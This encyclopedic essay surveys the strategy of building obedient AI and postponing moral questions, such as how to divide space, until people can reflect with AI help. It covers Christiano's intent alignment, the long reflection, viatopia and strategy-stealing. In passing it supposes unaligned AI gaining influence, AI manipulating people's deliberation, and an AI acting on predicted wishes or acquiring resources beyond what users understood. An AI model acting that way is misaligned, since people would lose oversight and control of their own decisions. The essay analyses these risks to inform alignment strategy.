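# Postponing value questions until obedient AI can help people answer them

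## Obedient AI and the plan to settle value questions later

Deferring value questions is a strategy for developing advanced AI. Its supporters would build systems that try to do what their users want. They would leave the hardest moral questions open while the technology is new, and people would settle them later with the AI's help. A value question is a question about what is good, right or worth pursuing that facts alone do not settle. The strategy grew out of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and much of its vocabulary comes from essays and comment threads that researchers posted online in 2017 and 2018.

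Suppose a very capable AI carries out its user's requests as well as it can, and the user asks how humanity should divide the resources of space. The AI can estimate how many stars spacecraft could reach and how much energy each would yield. It can also describe possible divisions, such as an equal share for every living person, a share for every state, or a large reserve for people not yet born. It can't work out from this which division is best, because people don't agree on what would make a division good. The AI could choose a standard by itself and apply it. Under deferral, it would instead help with the parts of the problem that can be answered now and leave the rest open until people have thought about it for longer.

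### What it means for an AI to be obedient

The user in this example is the AI's principal, the person or body whose wishes an AI system is trying to serve. Commercial systems usually have several principals. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, uses the word for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These include the businesses that build products on Claude and the people who use those products. Claude should also consider the interests of other people, such as third parties to a conversation, but they are not its principals. When the question is how to divide space, nearly everyone alive now and everyone who will live later is a third party.

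In April 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the definition of alignment that the strategy relies on. An AI is aligned with its operator (here, its principal) if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Under this definition, alignment includes getting an AI to try to do the right thing but not finding out which thing is right, which is a separate problem. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk, Christiano used the more specific name "intent alignment" for the same property. In plainer terms, an intent-aligned AI is an obedient one.

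Christiano compared such a system to a human assistant who is doing their best for an employer. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect and still be trying to help. Suppose the assistant buys apples, believing that the employer likes them, when the employer prefers oranges. Christiano would call the assistant aligned, because the assistant was trying to get what the employer wanted. Knowing more would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned. By the same reasoning, an AI is still aligned if it wrongly concludes that its user favours equal shares for every state and drafts a plan for dividing the galaxy on that basis.

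An aligned AI would also be trying to do what its principal wants when it decides whether to ask for clarification. Christiano expected it to weigh how much the decision matters to the principal, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. A guess may be enough when choosing between apples and oranges, but an aligned AI has good reason to ask before it acts on the division of space, because the stakes are enormous and any guess is weak. Christiano allowed that it might misjudge when to ask, too.

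Christiano admitted that the definition was very imprecise. "Trying" is hard to apply to a machine, because the goal that training rewards may differ from the one the trained system pursues. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, for instance, but it would be wrong to say that people are motivated to have as many descendants as possible. Christiano thought "what the operator wants" was even more troublesome. In the discussion below his essay, he explained that he meant an idealised version of a person's wants, which is hard to define, rather than whatever the person wants at the moment. Wei Dai, an independent researcher who writes on AI safety and philosophy, replied that most people use "want" and "values" to mean someone's current understanding of what they want, so readers would keep misunderstanding Christiano.

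The two meanings lead to different behaviour. If the user wants her own country to have most of the nearby stars, an AI that serves her current wish can begin planning at once, but one that serves what she would want after years of thought has to predict her conclusion or wait for her to reach it.

### The plan in four steps

Deferral builds on this definition in a sequence.

1. Developers build obedient AI without first working out a complete account of what is good.
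2. People use it to avoid catastrophe, including wars and the loss of control to other AI systems.
3. People use it to help them reflect on the questions they left open.
4. They decide, and act on what they have decided.

*Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay by Christiano, discusses what the opening step requires. An AI that learned a person's values in the ambitious sense would know their preferences about the very long run, well enough that if humanity disappeared tomorrow it could rebuild the kind of civilisation people would have wanted. It would have to make judgments about matters on which people are unsure and often inconsistent. An AI that learned values in the narrow sense would pick up nearer aims, such as getting the user an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Christiano also counted some weightier aims as narrow, such as staying in effective control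 of one's AI systems and better understanding what one wants. He conceded that it was unclear whether anything short of the ambitious version could solve the problem people ultimately care about.

In *Corrigibility* (2017) he hoped such a system would help people find out whether they had built the right AI, correct their mistakes, stay informed about what it was doing and clarify their own preferences. He called an AI with these properties corrigible, a word other researchers had often used for narrower behaviour such as respecting an off switch. He did not think developers needed to build an AI that exactly shared humanity's values or philosophical views. Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, predicts in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) that the makers of the first AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at the human level, will probably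 aim for a system that follows instructions and checks what its users mean. This approach avoids the hard problem of specifying human values precisely.

Writers differ more over what comes next. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Herd hopes that the first people to control a superhuman AI will declare a worldwide moratorium on building others, share the benefits broadly so that other governments agree, and use their AI to enforce the ban. They would then have that obedient AI work out how to build a successor that acts on human values directly, launch it, and leave the future to it. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill instead emphasizes a society that can go on steering itself. One option he describes is the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what a flourishing society would be.

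Christiano suggested that an AI could help a person reflect long before it understood their deepest values. It might know enough about their immediate aims to catch errors in their reasoning, since people who are deliberating generally do not want to make errors. He imagined combining this help with a great deal of time, a large community of advisers and automated tools. One could then define a good outcome as one that the person would judge valuable after extensive deliberation of this kind. Such an AI would leave the verdict to the user who asked about space, but it might point out that her argument for equal shares contradicts something she said about future generations, or depends on a wrong figure for how many stars are within reach.

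Supporters would postpone several kinds of question. One is population ethics, which concerns how the number of people who exist, and which people they are, affect how good the world is. One dispute is over whether creating additional happy lives makes the world better. Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* lists population ethics and the question of which creatures to care about among the decisions that are far from ordinary experience. A recent form of the second question is the moral status of digital minds, or whether an AI system or a simulated person could have interests that count for their own sake. Anthropic has left this open for its own product, calling Claude's moral status "deeply uncertain" in a passage reproduced in eWeek's *Anthropic Offers Moral AI Solution With 'Claude's Constitution'*.

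How space should be used depends on whether extra happy lives make the world better and on who counts as a person. If extra happy lives do make the world better, empty star systems are a lost opportunity. If they don't, little would be lost by leaving most of those systems alone. Giving every person an equal share would have very different results if digital minds counted as people, and an owner could make a billion copies of one overnight, than if only humans counted.

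### Motivation, competence and an early objection

Soon after Christiano posted his definition, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah restated it as a way of dividing the problem into motivation and competence. The first part is building an AI that is trying to do what people want, and the second is making it capable enough to succeed. Shah contrasted this with an older division between defining the behaviour researchers want from an AI and getting a system to produce it.

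Shah preferred the split between motivation and competence mainly because it puts the major, urgent difficulty in one part. An AI that is trying to do what people want can still make mistakes, but Shah thought it much less likely to cause something like human extinction (though it might, for example by building a successor that was not aligned). Under the older division, even a slight error in the definition can be disastrous, because a powerful system will exploit the error. Shah also found the new split closer to real life, where it is easy to imagine a person who sincerely wants to help you but hard to imagine one who could work out the best possible behaviour for achieving all your goals. But Shah noted that the split was informal, that little research had used it, and that the older approach had a developed mathematics behind it.

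Working out a good division of space falls on the competence side of this line. So does most moral philosophy, and this troubled Wei Dai. He agreed with most of Shah's list of advantages and drawbacks, but added another drawback, which was that the split moves problems he considered crucial and urgent out of "AI alignment" and into a category that sounds less important. His examples were helping people understand their own values better and defending those values against manipulation by other AI systems. Dai thought the split could be very useful for breaking a large problem into parts, but he denied that it also separates urgent work from less urgent work.

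Part of the dispute was about the meaning of "alignment". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that did much of the early work in the field, had published a broader definition that covered everything needed for advanced AI to produce good outcomes in the real world. Dai worried that someone who knew this definition and heard a researcher express cautious optimism about alignment would think the optimism extended to the moral questions too.

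Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to settle which research comes first, and conceded that he should not have written that the excluded problems were "much less urgent". But he kept the distinction because he thought the problems were different in kind and wanted to compare their importance openly. He also thought people could fairly easily postpone the question of how to deliberate, since they would not need an answer until they were deliberating, but that helping them avoid errors when they did deliberate might be more urgent.

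Christiano and Dai also compared rough personal estimates. Christiano put the chance of solidly superhuman AI within 20 years at more than one in three, counting in "subjective" years, which pass faster than calendar years when AI speeds up change. He guessed that alignment failures would destroy about 20% of the value of the future in those scenarios. Together, these estimates imply a loss of roughly 0.3% a year over the 20 years. He thought work on how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective. Dai thought the danger of well-motivated AI corrupting human values was comparable to the danger from badly motivated AI, and put each above 20% if superhuman AI came within that period. He knew of about 20 people working full-time on AI motivation and none working on the corruption of values. Dai pointed out that even if Christiano was right about the factor of ten, a proportionate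 split would put two people on the neglected problem, and Christiano was happy with that ratio.

By 2021 Christiano was giving the matter more prominence. He told Filan that, apart from misalignment, the danger of the early transition to AI that scared him most was that humanity would go wrong in working out what it wants to do with the universe. He said a society gets few tries at this, because people who have gone down a bad path will end up content with where it led.

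### Why the plan matters now

When Christiano and Dai had their exchange, AI that could help with such questions was a distant prospect. Forethought now says many of the world's biggest companies are racing to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. Askell and colleagues think many copies of Claude, working autonomously, may soon make decades of scientific progress in a few years.

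People may have little time to carry out the middle steps of the plan. In the 2021 interview, Christiano's best guess was that AI would make human labour obsolete one to five years after it doubled human productivity.

Developers are already choosing how obedient their systems should be. Askell and colleagues want Claude to put human oversight ahead of its broader ethical principles during the current period of AI development, because training is imperfect and people need to be able to find and correct a model's flaws. They say this does not mean "blind obedience", even towards Anthropic. Claude may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not undermine the people with proper authority to stop Claude.

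## What is postponed, and what kind of reflection is meant to answer it

People defer a value question when they deliberately leave it open so that a later process can answer it. They have to know that the question exists and, in the meantime, avoid actions that would make one answer permanent. Someone also has to be able to take the question up later, with the means to investigate it and a way to reach a decision.

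### Ignoring, guessing, delegating and deferring

A food agency that has never thought about shrimp is ignoring the question of how much their suffering matters. If, until better evidence arrives, it assumes that their suffering matters a little and makes farms stun them before slaughter, it has answered the question provisionally. If it asks an AI system and adopts the verdict, the AI has answered. To defer the question, the agency would have to admit that it doesn't know the answer, avoid steps it couldn't reverse (such as licensing an industry too large to close), and arrange for someone to find out.

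In a 2018 interview, which MichaelA included in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill distinguished postponing value questions from letting an AI answer them. His proposal for the question of where society ought to go was to "punt it". He imagined that people had learned to control AI and that "lapdog AIs" were running the economy. He thought it would be reckless to tell these systems to figure out what is right and then do it, even though he had some sympathy for the view that moral questions have correct answers. He preferred that AI systems do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new experiences that inform people's judgment, while people decide what is right. But he accepted that people might gradually hand over more of the decisions to AI over a very long time.

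A harder case is a government that bans the creation of digital minds "until we know more". The ban is deliberate, and it protects the option that is easier to lose. Lawmakers can lift a ban, but nobody can easily undo the creation of a billion minds, since deleting them might amount to killing them. Still, the government is acting as though one answer were right while the ban lasts. If happy digital lives make the world better, every year without them is worse than it could have been. The government has therefore provisionally answered the practical question of whether anyone may build digital minds now, though it may have deferred the moral question of whether building them would be good.

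Whether a government defers the moral question by banning digital minds "until we know more" depends on the details. To enforce the ban, officials must decide which systems count as minds. If they count only simulations of human brains, companies can go on building other kinds of AI, and if some of those have interests of their own, the officials have already decided against them. The phrase "until we know more" also doesn't specify who will do the research. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) asks of proposals to pause AI development, "Pause until when, and for what purpose?" The same questions apply to this ban. A government has deferred the moral question if it pays for research on consciousness, exempts the necessary experiments from the ban, and names a body to report by a fixed date. If it does none of this, it has only imposed a ban with no condition for ending it.

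### The long reflection

The best-known proposal for the later process is the long reflection, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord developed. In the interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill says people would first reduce the risk of extinction almost to zero, then build a society that keeps as many options open as possible, perhaps ending poverty along the way. They would then hold off from settling the stars while they worked out what is valuable. MacAskill pictured perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another interview suggested a million years. He thought this a small delay for a species that might last for billions of years.

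MacAskill hoped the process would end with people of different values agreeing on a goal, though whether they would is an open question. If some disagreements remained, he thought people might compromise. Part of civilisation could pursue art and ordinary flourishing while other parts pursued pure bliss.

Ord's version is less formal, with life and progress in most areas carrying on during the reflection. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he compared the period to the Renaissance and guessed that centuries or more would be worthwhile. In July 2026, in the discussion below *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he wrote that the reflection would ideally take thousands of years. He had calculated an upper bound of millions of years, beyond which delay would lose an appreciable fraction of the future. He was wary of giving the reflection a formal structure, because philosophy had made progress over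 the last three thousand years without one and a formal process might get stuck.

Ord also said that he had imagined the reflection taking place before anyone builds superintelligence, and he thought MacAskill had too. People would think with the help of narrower and safer tools, much as they now use Wikipedia or proof-checking software. Deferral as a strategy for AI instead relies on a much more capable helper, which is closer to MacAskill's picture of AI systems that supply moral arguments. Building such a helper is risky, and Ord doesn't think humanity has to take that risk before it reflects.

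Dai thinks even the name "Long Reflection" is misleading, because it suggests that people mainly lack time to think. In his view, they are bad at philosophy, overrate their skill at it and are easy to manipulate. He proposes a "Long Self-Correction", also to take place before superintelligence, in which people slowly repair these flaws and may fail. Ord replied that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing, but they disagree about the order. Ord would first deal with the current dangers and build good defences, then take time to think. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until the correction is mostly finished, because flawed people could misdirect the process or end it early out of overconfidence.

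### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one form of "viatopia". In his essay for Forethought, he uses this word for a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody can yet describe that future. Adventurers lost in the wilderness can likewise climb to higher ground and look around without knowing where they should end up. MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims at it. He expects any utopia designed today to look abhorrent to wiser descendants. He also contrasts it with fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, which gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, for example on whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom first.

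MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's idea of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want. For a society, these might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. MacAskill adds conditions that help a society choose its direction, such as people willing to examine their values, debates in which better arguments win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

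A viatopia has no set period of reflection and no event that ends it. The whole society reflects alongside everything else it does. That avoids some of the trouble with a 10,000-year debate, but it also makes success harder to recognise. Whether a society is on track for a near-best future depends partly on which futures are best, and nobody knows that yet. MacAskill answers that people can often recognise a good position without knowing the destination, as when a teenager with no career plan gets an education. The analogy is convincing for abundance and peace but less so for the design of collective debates, where people who disagree about ethics may also disagree about which arguments are better.

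### Reflection that an AI predicts

In other proposals, the AI predicts what people would conclude if they reflected, so they don't have to spend centuries reflecting themselves. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act only where those predicted wishes agreed.

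The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the general approach the name "indirect normativity", and Pablo, in the wiki entry *Indirect normativity*, defines it as specifying an AI's values indirectly, for instance by reference to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. The appeal is that nobody has to write the values down. *Indirect decision theory* puts the idea in terms of a utility function, a rule that gives every possible world *w* a score:

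U(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after idealised reflection.

The AI then picks the action that maximizes the expected value of U(*w*). The user from the example about dividing space could give her AI this goal without knowing whether she favours equal shares, because the definition refers to the conclusion she would reach.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make such a goal mathematically precise. His definition starts from data about one person's brain and picks out a model that explains the data. It then places the modelled person in a simulated environment with unlimited computing power, where they could arrange pleasant surroundings, create a community of colleagues and take as long as they liked. The process ends by producing a number, and the AI's goal is to maximize it. The AI wouldn't have to run the simulation, only reason about its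 result, much as a reader of the definition can guess that worlds full of torture would score badly.

Readers found many ways this could go wrong. The imagined person might become resentful or mentally ill, or might fill the simulation with pleasures and never address the question. Early choices about the surroundings could change the person's values. Christiano did not consider the proposal an adequate way to control AI. He claimed only that, as far as he knew, it was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences. He later worried that a real AI might be unable to reason about so abstract a definition, and that people in such strange circumstances might decide badly.

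Predicted reflection can cover a very long imagined period while taking only as long as the AI needs to make its prediction. The imagined setting also protects the thinkers from outside interference. But if the AI acts on its prediction without waiting, it answers the question for living people, who may have no chance to reject the answer. If it reports the prediction and waits, they can treat it as advice, which fits MacAskill's rule that people should do the judging.

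### Settling some questions and passing on the rest

People could also decide only what they must decide now and leave the rest to better-informed successors. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sketches a way to define an AI's goals through a chain of such decisions. A person today judges only what happens to her over the next 24 hours and whom she would trust to judge after that. By default she trusts herself a day later, who does the same, and so on until the chain reaches someone who understands matters the first person does not, such as whether an alien form of life has moral value. Christiano gave the example that he might be unable to tell whether people in 2030 are doing well, so he would ask someone in 2029, after relying on someone in 2028 to confirm that 2029 was going well. He found the process a little scary, but not really worse than how people already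 plan their lives from one year to the next.

This scheme still relies on an AI's prediction, but Christiano wanted the people in the chain to be as similar as possible to those who would live in the resulting world, to address the strange circumstances of the 2012 version. He acknowledged that someone far along the chain might realise that an early choice was a mistake and keep quiet, because reporting it would lead the AI to choose a different future in which that person never exists.

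In an earlier exchange with Dai, a researcher described an AI that would shelter a group of people for a hundred years, gather resources and then give the group control. The group could settle some questions and put off the rest for another hundred years. Dai asked how many of them would vote to return to the shelter when they could have so much power outside it. He also thought they would need to be able to solve every important philosophical problem eventually. Christiano said the group only had to keep becoming wiser without losing its values, and that the shelter could grow into a small city and then a small country, so that staying inside would not be a great sacrifice.

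Reflection might be ongoing rather than a separate phase. *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) quotes the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt's suggestion that it could continue "into the deep future, tackling new (perhaps local) questions as they arise". Each question would then have its own deadline. People could leave the rules for a distant galaxy until settlers are close to reaching it, but they would have to decide who may send settlers before the first ships leave. The protection would have to last as long as the reflection, and each generation would have to avoid settling questions that belong to the next.

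### Would a pause freeze the world?

The economist Robin Hanson criticized the long reflection in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argued that many small choices are correlated across people and over time, and that within a few decades they add up to changes that people could reverse only at enormous cost, even if reversal is possible in principle. Preventing such changes for centuries would take far stronger coordination than preventing a few distinct dangers such as nuclear war or pandemics, enough to deserve the name "world government". In his view, the pause would also change people's values, since they would get used to a static world of discussion and many would come to think it ideal. If a small group could veto any proposal to end the pause, it might last forever.

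Ord calls this a straw man. He says neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection is over. They would hold back only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading humanity across the galaxy, and people could take even those steps once they had found a low-risk version. Hanson allowed that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, so the two sides disagree partly about how much the proposal would stop.

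Someone still has to decide which steps are radical. In an online discussion of Hanson's argument, one defender suggested allowing any change that people could in principle reverse. A critic answered that if it doesn't matter how hard a change is to reverse, almost nothing except extinction is irreversible. Another participant gave the example of a treatment that stops biological ageing. It would change society permanently, yet it is hard to imagine governments funding research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding anyone to live past 120 for the next thousand years. Ord's narrower pause avoids the total stagnation Hanson objects to, but it still needs a worldwide authority, or something close to one, wherever a radical technology offers people a large personal benefit.

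### Thinking cut off from practice

The pseudonymous writer Larks argued in 2022 that a long reflection could make people worse at reflecting. Groups that misunderstand the world suffer for it through hunger, war and commerce. Without these pressures, Larks expected ideas to spread because they are fun to believe, or because they let people show loyalty or shame doubters. Without economic growth, people can gain only at one another's expense, so they use moral arguments to fight over who gets what. Larks thought universities had proved more vulnerable to such ideas than businesses, which lose money when they ignore reality. Larks recommended reflecting while the economy grows and people settle space, rather than before.

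Larks admitted that it isn't clear whether the long reflection rules out growth, and Ord's version doesn't. Larks's argument also depends on practical success leading people towards better values, but markets reward knowing what sells, and slavery was profitable for centuries. Larks's answer was that practical work trains habits, such as openness to new arguments and careful reasoning, that people can then use in moral philosophy. That is plausible, but it supports continuing engineering and business during the reflection, and that work could be done on Earth.

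The writer Lukas Gloor also worried that, because many altruists form their values in response to urgent problems, people might come to care about different things in a world where someone had already dealt with those problems. He said the conditions of reflection would shape its result, but he didn't say the result would be worse.

### Does protecting reflection require the answer?

Another critic doubted that anyone could protect a long reflection without already knowing much of what the reflection was supposed to discover. The protector would have to block influences that distort people's values and leave alone those that improve them. In the critic's example, an AI keeps the world stable, and someone complains that they unfairly have less influence on the debate because they hate posting on Facebook. If the AI corrects for this and every other reasonable complaint, it is steering the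 debate towards a result it could have worked out directly, and the people are only acting out coherent extrapolated volition. If it corrects for nothing, some undesirable process may capture the future.

Christiano gave a partial answer in his exchange with Dai about the sheltered group. He argued that an AI that protects people's deliberation needs to understand what security and good deliberation are, but doesn't need to resolve arbitrary questions in philosophy. Ord's looser version requires even less, because he expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them as they go. These replies work well against bombs and plagues, which a protector can recognise without any theory of value, but less well against AI systems skilled at persuasion, because a protector would have to tell fair argument from manipulation and may have to do so quickly.

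### Centuries of reflection in a few years

Several of these objections are weaker if the reflection is short. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay, draws on work at Forethought about how fast progress could become once AI can do intellectual work. It argues that as computing gets cheaper and AI improves, AI-assisted reflection might achieve much more in a few years than humans could in 1,000, and it calls this "Deep Reflection". Governments would have to hold off from settling space for perhaps a decade, which would give people much less time to grow attached to a static world than the centuries in Hanson's objection.

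The estimate assumes that AI can speed up moral philosophy as well as science, which is uncertain. It also reverses Ord's order, since people would need extremely capable AI before the reflection began. Such speed would also blur the line between helping people decide and deciding for them. If AI systems produce a thousand years of moral argument by the end of the decade, people will be able to read only a tiny part of it. They would have to rely on summaries and recommendations from other AI systems, or slow the process to a speed they could follow.

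A commenter below the essay objected that any step in a chain of reasoning may be wrong, so a long chain that nobody tests against the world is likely to contain a serious mistake. Faster thinking makes the chain longer without adding tests. An AI could write ten thousand pages in a day on whether people would flourish in a society where nobody ages, but people would still need decades to find out what living in one is like. The commenter concluded that moral reflection should happen alongside expansion into space and not delay it by much. *For A Deep Reflection* favors waiting because a society that had expanded a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with it.

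## The case for waiting, premise by premise

The argument for deferring value questions has five premises:

1. People are unsure which values are right.
2. People with AI help will judge better later than anyone can now.
3. The options open today will still be open then.
4. Waiting costs little.
5. The reflection will really take place.

If all five premises hold, people should build obedient AI, keep their options open and settle the hard questions later. The premises don't have to be certain. For example, a large improvement in judgment may justify a delay that does serious harm. But one premise failing badly can defeat the argument even if the other four hold. If people lose all control of space, for instance, knowing how best to divide it will be of little use to them.

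### Uncertain values and better judgment

The first premise requires doubt about questions whose answers change what people should do. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give an example in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, using a rough model of a future in which a civilisation like today's spreads through space along with farmed and wild animals. When they weighted each creature's welfare by its number of neurons, the future came out good overall, because happy humans dominated the total. When they used the square root of that number, it came out bad, because suffering wild animals dominated instead. An animal with a ten-thousandth of a human's neurons counts for a ten-thousandth as much as a human under the first rule, but a hundredth as much under the second. Nobody knows whether either rule is right, yet the choice between them determines whether settling space looks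 good or bad.

Defenders of the premise also point to past mistakes. MacAskill observes in his Forethought essay on viatopia that writers since Plato have described ideal societies that look dystopian to later readers. This is good evidence against trusting anyone's blueprint for the far future, but weaker evidence against narrower judgments, such as that torture is wrong. The premise gives no reason to leave those judgments open.

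The premise also does not require a moral truth to discover. In the interview with Filan, Christiano said that people who believe in moral truth can ask whether humanity will converge on it, while people who don't can still ask whether they would be happy with who they become.

The second premise holds only if later people have better information and arguments, and we would still have reason to trust their judgment. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, draws a comparison with medicine. If AI is about to make drug discovery much faster, there is limited benefit in paying for more searches by hand today. MacAskill and Moorhouse list consciousness and population ethics among the subjects people still understand poorly, and expect rapid intellectual progress to change how people think about them. The comparison with medicine is imperfect,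 because a clinical trial can show that a drug works and ethics has no equivalent test. How well people would judge with AI help is therefore a large, separate question.

### Moral option value

Moral option value is the value of keeping choices open while learning which one is right. Suppose people are deciding whether to settle distant galaxies. They think settlement is equally likely to be very good, worth +10, or very bad, worth −10, while leaving the galaxies empty is worth 0. If they settle now, the expected value is 0. If they wait until they know the answer and settle only if it would be good, the expected value is 5. That gain of 5 is the option value. It depends on waiting being easier to reverse than settling, since people may be unable to call back ships they have already sent.

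Some writers use this reasoning to argue for preventing human extinction. If humanity survives, it can decide later whether its future is worth having, but it can't reverse extinction. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* objects that people in the worst futures are very unlikely to be willing or able to reflect carefully and stop.

In the galaxies example, suppose settlement would be bad only where cruel or careless people control the ships. Those people will launch regardless of the moral evidence, so waiting gives +10 in half the cases and −10 in the other half, and the average is 0 again. Someone can still choose not to launch in every case, but that option has lost all its value because the people who hold it won't use it when settlement would be bad.

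Brauner and Grosse-Holz add that people good enough to refrain from settling space for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly decently, so their restraint prevents little harm. Gloor, whom *The option value argument* quotes at length, makes a similar point but concedes that option value still raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit", because later people will know more and, even after careful reflection, some risk of terrible suffering will remain for them to reduce.

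A commenter below the essay thought the reasoning worked best when the person who wants the options open will be the one choosing. An AI built to make paperclips could reflect for a long time on whether they should be green or blue, but that wouldn't reassure anyone. Another commenter noted that the objection applies to one argument for preventing extinction, not to the general case for keeping options open. That is right, but anyone relying on the general case still has to say who will have the options and why they would use them well.

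### Keeping up with rivals

The third premise can fail even without a catastrophe. While cautious people think, less cautious rivals may gather the money, computing power and territory needed to carry out any later decision. Christiano's answer, in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), relies on the assumption that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence, such as money or energy, can be used for many different ends.

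The name comes from game theory. In some symmetric games where an extra move never hurts, mathematicians can prove that the second player has no strategy that guarantees a win. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible.

Christiano's version is looser. Suppose people with obedient AI control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The people could split into 99 groups, each as rich as the unaligned AI, and each group could have its own obedient AI copy whatever the unaligned AI does. On average, people would end up with 99% of the influence.

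If this is right, people can postpone value questions without falling behind. Two countries that disagree about space could each tell their AI systems to keep their citizens safe and build up resources, then spend years working out what they want. A rival AI with a fixed goal would have no head start, because it too would begin by securing energy and computers.

Christiano recognises several ways in which people could still lose ground:

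- Researchers may fail to solve alignment. An unaligned AI would then have an advantage in thinking that people could not copy.
- People may care less about the distant future than their rivals do. Christiano expects this to give the rivals a one-time advantage that does not keep growing.
- People may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. He conceded this one in the discussion below his essay and said that it probably belonged in the essay itself.
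- Their AI systems may be unable to protect them physically from the fallout of the competition.
- Rivals may manipulate them while they deliberate. Christiano doesn't think that obedient AI solves this problem, and he isn't sure there is a clean solution.
- Negotiations may take too long. Two sides might have agreed to share power when neither knew who would win, but one may be far ahead before they finish talking.

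Dai thought obedience would put an AI at a disadvantage, because people make many mistakes in pursuing their long-term goals and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that plans for itself. He added that people can't tell an AI to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that he imagined users asking for flexible influence they could use later and leaving the AI to work out which resources to acquire, rather than giving orders such as "start a car company". Dai answered that Christiano's earlier essays had described much narrower requests, like scheduling an appointment. He suspected Christiano of relying on narrow requests when arguing that obedient AI is safe and on broad ones when arguing that it can compete.

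Christiano said he had meant what users would prefer on reflection, and that the AI he had in mind would know as much as its rivals about which resources are useful. This makes the AI more competitive but also gives it more to interpret. A user who asks for "flexible influence" may not be able to tell whether buying up a country's power stations is what she would have wanted.

Even if the assumption holds, people would keep their share of influence but could lose some of the options they might want to use it on. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that certain distributions of power, values or institutions may become effectively permanent within the lifetimes of people alive now, for example when AGI arrives. Protecting those options may also require permanent choices. The EA Forum wiki entry *Long reflection* reports the criticism that almost eliminating the risk of catastrophe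 would require irreversible decisions about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds. These are among the decisions the reflection is supposed to inform.

### What a delay costs

The cost of waiting depends on what people postpone and whose interests they count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it now carries a probability *x* of killing everyone, a launch raises life expectancy when

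(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97%. Launching at once is not always best, because the risk may fall if people wait. When Bostrom added progress in safety to the model, the best delay was typically a few years, and longer only if the initial risk was very high and progress was slow.

These figures are a strong argument against spending centuries on reflection before anyone builds superintelligence, but a much weaker one against building obedient AI first, because doctors could use it to cure diseases while philosophers debated population ethics. Most of the remaining loss would come from leaving stars unused, and if civilisation could last a billion years, a decade's delay is only a hundred-millionth of that time. But anyone who builds the AI before answering value questions, in order to save lives sooner, also takes the risk of misalignment sooner.

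The fourth premise is also easier to accept for someone who gives weight to all the people who might exist in the future. Bostrom notes that, on this view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. When he introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he cautioned that the paper leaves this view out and doesn't establish which timeline would be best overall.

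### Whether anyone will reflect

The fifth premise requires someone to start the reflection and people with power to act on its conclusions. Christiano's picture of the future gives one reason for hope. He expects that once AI systems do most of the work and competing, a person's own efforts will barely affect who wins, leaving people free to deliberate. He also thinks they could change slowly and keep living recognisable lives meanwhile.

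People who have time to reflect may not do so, and others may ignore those who do. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that government officials could already get better advice by consulting impartial experts, yet often choose advisers for their loyalty or ideology. They may likewise follow only the AI advice they find appealing. A postponed question might then stay unanswered indefinitely, even with excellent help available.

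### An illustrative model

A small model shows how the premises combine. Its numbers are illustrative and not estimates. Outcomes are scored so that 1 is the best future people could reach and 0 is no better than an empty universe. Deciding now is worth *p*. Waiting *n* years is worth

*S*(*rq* + (1 − *r*)*d*) + (1 − *S*)*d* − *nc*, where *S* = (1 − *h*)^*n*.

Here *h* is the chance each year that the options close, so *S* is the chance that they are still open after *n* years. If they are, people reflect with probability *r* and reach an outcome worth *q*. If the options have closed, or nobody reflects, people get a default outcome worth *d*. Each year of delay costs *c*. The formula simplifies to

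*d* + *Sr*(*q* − *d*) − *nc*.

In other words, people can count on the default, and with probability *Sr* they get the improvement that reflection brings.

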